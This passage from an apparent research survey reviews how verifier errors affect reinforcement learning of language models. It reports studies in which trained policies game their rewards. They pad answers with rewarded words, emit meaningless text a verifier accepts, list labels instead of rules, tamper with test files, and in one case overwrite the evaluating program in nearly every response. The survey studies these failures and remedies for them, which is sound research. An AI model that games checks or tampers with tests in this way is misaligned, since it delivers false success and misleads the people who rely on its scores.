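In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures, which should be easy to fix. Another checker never rejected an equivalent answer that it could parse, but it returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of the rewrites. It also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01 percent. This tolerance suits a rounded measurement but not a count of arrangements.

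The range of 53.8 to 95.2 percent somewhat exaggerates how much the checkers differ, because Xin scored each one only on the kinds of answer it was meant to handle. Without the 2,000 reference answers that Xin made up to cover rare formats, the range narrows to 57.5 to 88.3 percent. Policies also don't produce these rewrites in equal proportions, so the figures aren't estimates of recall during training.

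### Adding a model to recover correct answers

Since the rules rarely accepted a wrong answer, Huang and colleagues kept them and used a language model to recheck only the responses the rules rejected. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second checker, recall on the DeepScaleR problems rose from 93.5 to 96.8 percent, and precision fell from 99.5 to 98.6 percent.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on DeepScaleR with each reward. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rules alone and to 57.3 with the combined verifier, though training with the combined verifier took about a quarter longer. These scores come from the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) in each run.

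The team next fine-tuned the small verifier on about 20,000 examples of correct judgments. On the responses that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49 to 62 percent and its precision from 68 to 73 percent, but it worked less well as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward from this verifier rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell. The policy had begun to write single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint averaged 55.6, barely above the average with the rules alone, and accuracy later collapsed.

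This verifier also failed on two other training sets. The policy trained on Skywork-OR1 averaged 55.5, compared with 58.7 with the rules alone. The policy trained on the general science questions scored 35.9 on a graduate-level science test, down from 36.4 before training. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. The reward from another fine-tuned verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout its run.

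### Unit tests that accept faulty code

Programs that check code more often have the opposite problem of accepting wrong code, because a test suite tries only the inputs its author chose. In each of the 500 tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a real problem in an open-source project. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that the project's developers wrote the tests to confirm that their own fix worked, so the tests may also pass a faulty one.

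In one task, the model has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests never include a password stored as a number, so 25 patches pass even though they don't convert the password to text. Yu and colleagues used language models to write stricter tests, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, or about 20 percent. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

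Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues reviewed all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found that new tests in 53 of them depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Rajan found that 61.9 percent of the repair tests a language model wrote failed on the reference patch.

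Rajan's main experiment asked a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. A patch counted only if it behaved differently from the reference patch when both ran on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4 percent of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8 percent on average. The tests were the same for both models, so the rate depends on the model as well as the tests. Different behavior is not always a fault, and Sonnet 5.5's patches differed on an input mentioned in the task description for only 21.8 percent of the tasks.

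A better guide to ordinary errors is how often models asked for a correct patch write a wrong one that passes the tests. Rajan examined 873 patches that other researchers had used as training examples because the patches passed their tests. Of these, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the reference patch on a case the task described. A language model judged 6.9 percent to be wrong fixes and the rest of the differences to be harmless or unclear.

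### Unit tests that reject correct code

The tests in one training set can both reject correct fixes and accept wrong ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. It used two families of language models to look for requirements in the tests that a correct fix might not meet, write such a fix, and run the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55 percent, the tests rejected a fix that at least one model family rated as a reasonable reading of the task. On a sample of the audited tasks, 26.1 percent of the distinct patches that passed the tests broke behavior that had worked before.

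One task requires a warning that a feature will be removed. The task doesn't specify the warning's wording, but the tests require the exact sentence from the original project. All eight responses in one GRPO group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording. The update therefore favored reciting the project's sentence over fixing the problem. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a similar pattern in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Of the 102 problem tasks revised in its audit, 75 had tests that were too narrow.

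These errors can make a task look harder than it is. Zhang and colleagues found such a test in 74 percent of the tasks that their starting model never solved, but in only 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding a sentence stating the missing requirement raised the model's successes from none to seven out of eight.

They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Training on the audited tasks raised scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points more than training on the original tasks, averaged over three runs. Dropping the never-solved tasks without an audit gave no such gain, because the flawed tasks among them had contributed almost nothing to learning. New tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches also made no detectable difference. But the benchmarks' own tests accept some wrong patches too,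 so they couldn't have shown whether the model wrote fewer of them.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

These problems can also affect proof checkers. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, but it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel can't check the translation.

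In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks for faulty translations. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible defects and proved that 398 were real. These numbers are not error rates, because the versions overlap and one benchmark accounts for about half the proven defects. That benchmark declared its problems as axioms, so a proof could cite the statement it was supposed to prove.

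Other defects come from differences between Lean and ordinary mathematics. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0, which can silently change what a formula means. Translators also leave out parts of problems. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the formal version contained only the inequality. A policy could earn the full reward with a valid proof of the inequality alone.

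Faulty translations can also make a problem impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements and ran two theorem-proving models on both versions. Neither model proved any of the defective statements, but one proved three of the corrected ones and the other proved two. The kernel made no mistake in either case, but the reward would have been wrong for anyone who wanted the original problems solved.

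### Agent tasks and changes nobody requested

An agent that operates software can do everything the user asked and also make changes the user didn't ask for. In a program's specification, the postcondition describes the changes that must happen, and the frame condition limits all other changes. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether the checkers of two agent benchmarks enforce the frame condition.

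Abrich started from runs known to be correct, changed one thing in each, and inspected the stored data to confirm the effect before calling the checker. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The checker accepted an edited run that sent one of the requests twice, because it looks for a matching request to each coworker but doesn't count the requests. Duplicates passed in all six tasks built from two of the 16 templates tested. In WorkArena, where agents fill in business forms, the checker accepted all 36 valid runs that entered a value in a field not mentioned in the task, at least when it ran only once, after the form was submitted.

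When Abrich instead left out requested work or entered a wrong value, neither checker accepted an incorrect result. Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the checkers' code, so the contrast partly reflects where he looked, and the numbers don't measure how often agents make such mistakes.

A policy also can't exploit these errors in the usual sense. A run with a duplicate request earns the same reward as the correct run, so training doesn't favor it. But if a policy already sends duplicates, perhaps because it retries when a response is slow, the reward won't correct that.

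### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Software testers use fuzzing, feeding a program many unusual inputs, to find bugs that ordinary use might not reveal. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this idea to verifiers. The method generates altered responses whose correctness is known, then runs both the verifier and a stricter version on them. A response that only the original verifier accepts points to a possible loophole, which the developer can fix before training.

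Ray audited verifiers with deliberate bugs, which accepted 83 percent of wrong mathematics answers, 87 percent of faulty tool calls (structured messages that operate other software) and 56 percent of incorrect programs. The rates are high because Ray chose the bugs and test cases to match each other. The audit is more useful for measuring how much each repair helps. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number of wrong mathematics answers accepted from 100 to 28 out of 120. Adding a check for contradictory answers eliminated none of the remaining 28, and a tighter numerical comparison eliminated them all.

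Ray also ran existing software on some of the same cases. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 responses labeled as wrong. All ten mentioned the right value but didn't present it as the final answer in the required way, so whether accepting them was an error depends on how strict the task is about format. Another program accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it had failed to read any of them. Fuzzing can find only the kinds of error that someone thought to generate, so finding no errors doesn't rule out other kinds.

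### What decides the direction of error

Mathematics checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers and unit tests by accepting wrong ones, but a checker's type doesn't determine which error it makes more often. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. They also cite a learned reward model that accepted 2.0 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

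Whether a hand-written check errs by rejecting correct responses or accepting wrong ones depends largely on what its author had to foresee. An answer checker accepts only the forms its author anticipated, so it rejects correct answers written in other forms. With a test suite, the author has to anticipate faults instead, and code with an unexpected fault passes. A unit test that requires one exact sentence works like an answer checker, so it errs by rejecting. AppWorld's checker has a list of required changes but no complete list of forbidden ones, so extra changes can pass.

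Repairs don't carry over between tasks because each one covers something the author had failed to foresee about a particular kind of answer. Ignoring extra spaces is harmless when checking a number, but indentation affects what a Python program does. Accepting 45° for π/4 is right if the question leaves the unit open, but not if it asks for radians. Abrich's repair for the dinner task requires exactly one new request for each coworker who owes money. The other flawed template, which adds songs to a queue, needed a different count. The repaired queue checker still passed an agent that had also started playing music.

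Repairing tasks one at a time is slow and leaves errors behind. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes the cleanup of a benchmark of 731 coding tasks. One automated audit alone flagged 387 of them for revision. Rajan reports that the maintainers repaired or removed 480 tasks in 404 hours of engineers' time. In a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, Rajan still found 23 that accepted a wrong patch.

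Very narrow checks can be accurate. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained models to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims. A language model wrote a separate checking program for each of 4,707 claims. One of the paper's authors reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions on the trained models' answers and agreed with 97.7 percent of them. Of the 101 accepted answers, 2 were wrong. But each program can check only the claim it was written for, and the method works only because a proposed counterexample is easy to test.

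### From a fixed sample to a changing policy

A checker that rejects all 1,000 incorrect responses in an audit could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a training run with 400,000 incorrect responses would reward about 1,200 of them, and GRPO would reinforce whatever they have in common.

This calculation assumes that the responses in training resemble those in the audit, but training changes them. The policy produces more of whatever the checker accepts, including kinds of response that were rare or absent in the audit. Even without training against the checker, the error rate can change when the responses come from a different source. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68 percent of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one.

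Results from deliberate attacks on a verifier don't reliably predict the outcome of training either. Huang and colleagues tested their verifiers on meaningless answers to 471 problems. The original small verifier accepted 23.6 percent of answers made of empty symbols, and the fine-tuned version accepted 29.5 percent. In training, the policy exploited only the fine-tuned verifier. They suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original.

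An audit can also make a flaw look more harmful than it is. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new problems the resulting model scored within 0.20 points of a model trained with stricter tests.

Auditors can narrow the gap by repeating the audit as the policy changes. Huang and colleagues noticed the reward hacking because, at each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o judge the policy's current responses to 1,000 problems drawn from the training set.

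## Training experiments with known flaws in the reward

An audit can find a checker's mistakes, but it can't show whether a policy will learn to exploit them. To test that, researchers train a policy on a task where they can also compute the intended reward. They often add a flaw to a correct checker, train the policy only on the flawed reward, and track both rewards. They then compare the results with those of a run that used the correct checker. If the runs were otherwise identical and the difference in results persists across repeated runs, the flaw caused it.

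A program can compute the intended reward exactly for only a few tasks, so most of these experiments train small models on arithmetic, logic puzzles or short programs.

### Rewards flipped at random

Policies can improve in training even when many rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions were rewarded and correct ones were not. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without the reversals.

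This fits the theory of random errors, which predicts that learning goes in the right direction as long as J, defined as 1 − FPR − FNR, is positive. Here J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for half the questions, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

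How the errors are distributed also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write programs. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping every reward in up to 15 percent of the groups kept the best score within 2 points of a clean run, but flipping 10 percent of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same, and flipping all of them together leaves them the same. If each reward instead has an independent 10 percent chance of flipping, such a group of eight gets at least one flipped reward 57 percent of the time, and the policy then learns from noise.

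The same paper varied the two error rates separately. With both at 5 percent, the highest average score during training was 0.892. It was 0.896 when the reward rejected half of all correct programs, and 0.878 when it accepted half of all wrong ones. With both rates at 50 percent, the reward carried no information, yet the score still reached 0.781. The model could probably solve most of the problems from the start, which limited how much errors in the reward could lower its score. The small differences between the first three runs are therefore weak evidence that such errors are harmless.

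Losses were larger in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), where random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed length, a penalty for drift and no cap on changes in token probabilities. Restoring the cap in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so the setup may explain part of the losses.

That paper also proposes that a developer who knows the error rates divide the advantages by J, which restores the full difference between correct and wrong responses. This has to happen after GRPO standardizes the rewards, because standardizing would cancel it. The correction is exact for the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and approximate for GRPO itself. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics, with error rates estimated from a labeled sample. A related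 correction failed when the wrong reference answers were the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates.

### Rewarding a word

A policy can't learn to produce random errors, but it can learn to produce a word. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the right answer. They trained each model for 500 steps and tested it on 500 new problems:

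| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No flaw | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
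| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when half of its correct answers went unrewarded. Consistent rejections did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only slowed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo found a way around the language detector.

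Consistent false positives did much more damage. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the policy added it to the start of otherwise normal solutions. Soon almost every response earned the reward, so GRPO had few differences in reward to learn from and accuracy stopped rising. When the trigger was "python", the policy stopped doing the arithmetic and wrote code-like text with an invented result. Few responses contained the word at first, so an audit before training would have found a low false-positive rate and a J close to 1.

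To find out why one word was so much worse than the other, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a phrase t:

C(t) = average advantage, under a correct checker, of the responses that contain t

Suppose two of four responses are correct, so correct responses have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. If a phrase occurs in both correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A positive value means the phrase tends to accompany correct answers.

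The team then trained a separate copy of OLMo for each of 51 three-word phrases, rewarding any response that contained the phrase. "Reason step by" was common at the start and tended to appear with wrong answers. Rewarding it led the policy to repeat the prompt, and final accuracy was about 2 percent. "To the result" was equally common but tended to appear with correct answers, and accuracy in that run leveled off at 68 percent. "Let me verify" also tended to appear with wrong answers but was half as common, and it disappeared while the policy learned normally. The harm depended on how often the policy already used the phrase and on what else the policy did in responses that contained it.

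For the same reason, a flaw can harm one model but not another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect on it.

When "python" earned the reward for a wrong answer only 80 percent of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the policy didn't exploit the word and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that number is calculated with the correct checker and doesn't depend on how often the word earns the reward. A simpler explanation is that wrong answers with the word would earn only 0.5 on average, while solving the problems eventually earns about 0.86. This doesn't explain why the policy ignored the word early in training, when it solved only a fifth of the problems.

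Egashira and colleagues tried to remedy this by using the correct checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the rewarded phrase, along with correct arithmetic.

### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

The planted words were arbitrary, but a checker can have a similar flaw because it tests too little. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles that describe several trains and label each one as going east or not. The model has to find the rule behind the labels, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. A simple checker tests whether the model's answer gives every train in the puzzle the right label. A model can pass by listing the trains that go east, without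 finding any rule.

Helff and colleagues built a second checker that renames all the trains and cars before it applies the answer. Renaming breaks an answer that only lists names but not one that states a real rule. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and scored both copies with both checkers. For the model trained with the simple checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the simple checker's score kept rising while the renaming checker's score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the model trained with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

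Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to already released models. On the 250 hardest, 184 of GPT-5 nano's answers passed only the simple checker, as did 59 of GPT-5 mini's at its highest reasoning effort and one of GPT-5's. Models without RLVR training never gave such answers. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to RLVR, but this comparison is weaker evidence than the training runs because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo 3 models with RLVR training never listed labels either. OLMo 3.1, which had more of the same training, listed labels on 13 of 1,000 puzzles.

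### Explanations with an exact score

Most experiments can measure only whether the final answer is right. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can also score the reasons given for it. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. The decision depends on ten properties of the request, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which properties settled each decision.

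The intended reward is an F1 score, with small deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. It combines precision, the share of the cited properties that matter, with recall, the share of the necessary properties that the explanation cites. The researchers weakened this checker in seven ways and trained the model for 150 steps with each version. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs:

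| Checker used in training | Final intended reward |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.731 |
| Exact checker | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |
| Confuses some related properties | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each property 15 percent of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Checks only recall | 0.692 |
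| Checks only whether the cited properties suffice | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last two checkers ignore irrelevant properties, so the policy cited more and more of them. Suppose three properties settle a decision and an explanation cites those three and five others. Both checkers give it full marks because the cited properties are sufficient and recall is perfect. But precision is only 3/8, so the F1 score is about 0.55.

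The checker that scored only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps the rewards in each group were equal and the model learned nothing.

The checker that lacked a rule did no measurable harm, although deleting the most influential rule changed 10.1 percent of all decisions in a separate audit. Arunkumar and colleagues had also found that this checker preferred the worse of two explanations 4 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the sufficiency checker and 50 percent for the decision checker. GRPO and similar methods compare responses, so wrong scores do little damage if they mostly preserve the responses' ranking.

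This gives developers something to measure before training, even though Egashira and colleagues found that an initial error rate predicts little. The same kinds of failure appeared when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and another model. In all ten repeated runs, the model trained with the sufficiency checker scored lower than the one trained with the exact checker, in seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the loss in score was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and the team couldn't explain why it was smaller.

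### Wrong answers shared across prompts

A checker may make a mistake on a single prompt or repeat it on many. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether the difference matters by training a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with factors from 2 to 9. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the checker's overall error rate.

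Suppose the network sometimes answers 17, which isn't the product of any of these pairs. If the checker accepts 17 for only one problem, training on that problem makes 17 more likely there. But the network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on each of the other 63 makes 17 less likely there too. If the checker accepts 17 for all 64 problems, training on the others doesn't counteract the error.

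Before reinforcement learning, an average of 12.8 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5 percent. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0 percent on average, though the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent. The difference was larger with GRPO, where the share fell by about 10 points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second. When every problem had its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

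Li and colleagues also tested which errors are worth repairing. They trained with a checker that accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to that problem, then removed one kind or the other. Both repairs eliminated the same number of errors. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7 percent accuracy, and removing the specific ones led to 90.9 percent. With a learning rate three times as high, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 either way, so someone looking only at the reward could not have told which repair worked better.

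The learning rate affected the size of the gap, and at the two highest rates, even wrong answers accepted for only a single problem became more common. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues had taught it the wrong answers beforehand. They present their result as a hypothesis about why earlier studies disagree, and nobody has yet tested it on full-sized language models.

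### Leaky code tests that did little harm

Ordinary unit tests have unintended flaws, which may be scattered in the way Li and colleagues found less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two sets of tests for 250 short Python exercises, the original with about three tests per exercise and an extended set with about 105. The original tests inflated the training reward but hardly lowered accuracy on new exercises. Over five pairs of runs, the upper confidence limit for the drop in accuracy was 0.75 points.

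The policy didn't seem to learn the errors it was rewarded for. The untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. On the exercise that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. An audit that took little compute also predicted where the errors would occur. It sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Ranking the exercises by this count gave a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by the number of wrongly rewarded programs during training. Repairing the tests of the 18 worst exercises would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

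The extended tests had faults too. A check of all 2,821 programs from the main model that they had flagged as wrongly rewarded confirmed that only 48 percent were wrong. Training raised accuracy on new exercises of the same kind by less than 3 points, which left little gain for the flaws to reduce. A loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of that gain. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that larger models would be unaffected by the same flaws in longer runs.

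### Hacking inherited from example solutions

Developers often train a model on another model's solutions before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that a few bad examples at this stage can determine whether the model later exploits a flaw in the reward. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It could earn the reward by doing this or by altering the files that define and check the problem.

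OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions. As is common practice, the team kept only the 15,599 that passed the check. But the check had the flaw under study, so the final set included some solutions that had passed by tampering (1.2 percent, or fewer than 200 examples).

Two of eight models learned to tamper when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The team then trained the other six on the examples first. Two of those six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, began tampering within 100 steps, and at their peak did so in 80 to 90 percent of responses. Llama-3.1-8B almost never tampered. Some of the smaller models that didn't learn to tamper had probably been trained on too few bad examples. When the team raised the share of bad examples to between 5 and 20 percent of a set of 2,000, Llama-3.2-3B eventually tampered about 80 percent of the time.

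The behavior also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a monitoring model checked the solutions that passed the visible tests. It classified 3 percent of those from the original Qwen2.5-7B as exploiting the tests, compared with 38 percent after both stages of training. These figures are approximate because the monitor's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

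Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the tampering examples beforehand worked best. Tampering stayed near zero, and the model eventually solved about 78 percent of the problems, more than with any other remedy. Penalties for tampering during reinforcement learning also let honest performance recover, and the largest penalty cut the HumanEval figure from 38 to 15 percent. Instructions not to alter the tests stopped most of the tampering but also lowered honest performance. The share of problems solved fell to zero with the strict wording and settled near 40 percent with a milder one.

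### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

All of these experiments evaluate a reward by the trained model's performance, but performance can improve even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi report that when Rulin Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, since good and bad responses are equally likely to receive them. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the improvement.

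Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's cap on changes in token probabilities as a reason random updates can help Qwen. With a cap of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its cap of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. GRPO limits decreases for both tokens, so random updates tend to favor whatever the model already does most. For Qwen, that included reasoning in code, which presumably helped it get answers right.

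Other researchers suspect that the model had memorized the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen in training, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead Qwen2.5 to recall memorized answers instead of reasoning.

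*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. It found that the cap's effect is too small to be a useful signal, and that it mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its choices. Some models outside the Qwen family also improved, which is hard to explain by a habit or memory specific to Qwen.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) adds to the case against a purely Qwen-specific explanation. It describes training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained random tokens in place of a question. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

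There were no training questions for the model to learn from, so the instruction must have prompted useful behavior that some of the random updates then reinforced. The instruction also specified the format of the final answer, so part of the gain may come from better formatting. The experiment doesn't rule out that Qwen had memorized test answers, and more than one explanation may be right. The competing studies used different prompts, caps and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

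A higher score for a Qwen model is weak evidence that its reward rule was good. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing the result with a run on random rewards, testing more than one family of models, and using problems published after the model's training data was collected.

### What the 58 studies have in common

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and repeat them. This explains why "python" did more harm than accepting half of all wrong answers at random. It also explains why researchers who flipped rewards at random could reach such different conclusions about noisy rewards from those who used errors that followed a pattern.

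The error rate still matters among errors of the same kind. In one cited study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10 percent of them lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The model can't trigger these errors by writing a particular phrase, but they reward mistakes it already tends to make.

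The evidence for the overall pattern comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Qwen and Llama behaved differently when researchers flipped rewards, included tampering in the examples or assigned rewards at random, so results from Qwen may not apply to other models. Most tasks were mathematical, few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents on long tasks to measure the effect of verifier errors.

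Researchers have tested remedies even less widely. Only seven of the studies tried a defense against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. One used Phi-4-mini, a small model that could overwrite the program evaluating it and did so in 99.9 percent of responses. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of responses that showed it. Overwriting fell to 24.9 percent, but the model solved only 12.0 percent of the problems, up from 1.2 percent. No remedy in the survey has worked against random, consistent and exploitable errors together.

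## Trials of one answer checker across many subjects

A checker written for mathematics usually can't score answers in chemistry or law, so developers who want to train on many subjects need either many rules or a broader one. Several teams have tried rewarding answers that agree with a reference answer, a rule that applies to any question with a stored reference. To judge agreement, some teams train a language model, while others measure the probability that the model being trained assigns to the reference answer.

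### A small model that judges agreement

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 questions with short answers from educational websites, in subjects such as physics, chemistry and finance. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight solutions to each question. The team dropped questions where all eight were right, because they were too easy, and questions where all eight were wrong, because many of these were faulty. They used Gemini's solutions and its verdicts on them to train a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, because running Gemini on every training response would have cost too much.

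This judge, General-Verifier, receives the question, the reference answer and the final answer extracted from the response. It writes its reasoning and then a verdict of true or false. In one example, the reference answer for the work done in pushing a box is 4.9 J, and the response gives 4.9 N·m. The judge accepts the answer because the units are equivalent here, but a rule-based checker rejects it. The judge also accepts a pressure of 26.32 torr where the reference answer has 26.3.

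Some parts of the reward are still hand-written. A response without a recognizable final answer gets −0.5. A correct answer gets 1 point, minus 0.05 for each unit by which its length differs from the reference answer's, up to a deduction of 0.5. A correct answer with a sentence of explanation can therefore lose half its reward.

Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, General-Verifier accepted 78.7 percent and the rule-based checker accepted 22.2 percent. These figures measure only recall, because the sample contained no answers that Gemini had rejected. The gap was much smaller when Ma and colleagues used each checker to train the same 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, the model trained with General-Verifier scored 60.1 percent and the one trained with rules scored 58.1. In mathematics, the scores were 50.4 and 50.0.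 Training with a checker that misses most correct answers can evidently still improve a model a good deal, although progress with the rules stopped at about step 60 while the other run was still improving.

### The policy's own probabilities as a reward

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, did without a judge. Their method, VeriFree, works as follows:

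1. The policy writes its reasoning and stops before the final answer.
2. The training program appends the reference answer.
3. The program reads off the probability that the policy assigns to each token of the reference answer and multiplies these probabilities.
4. The product is the reward for the reasoning.

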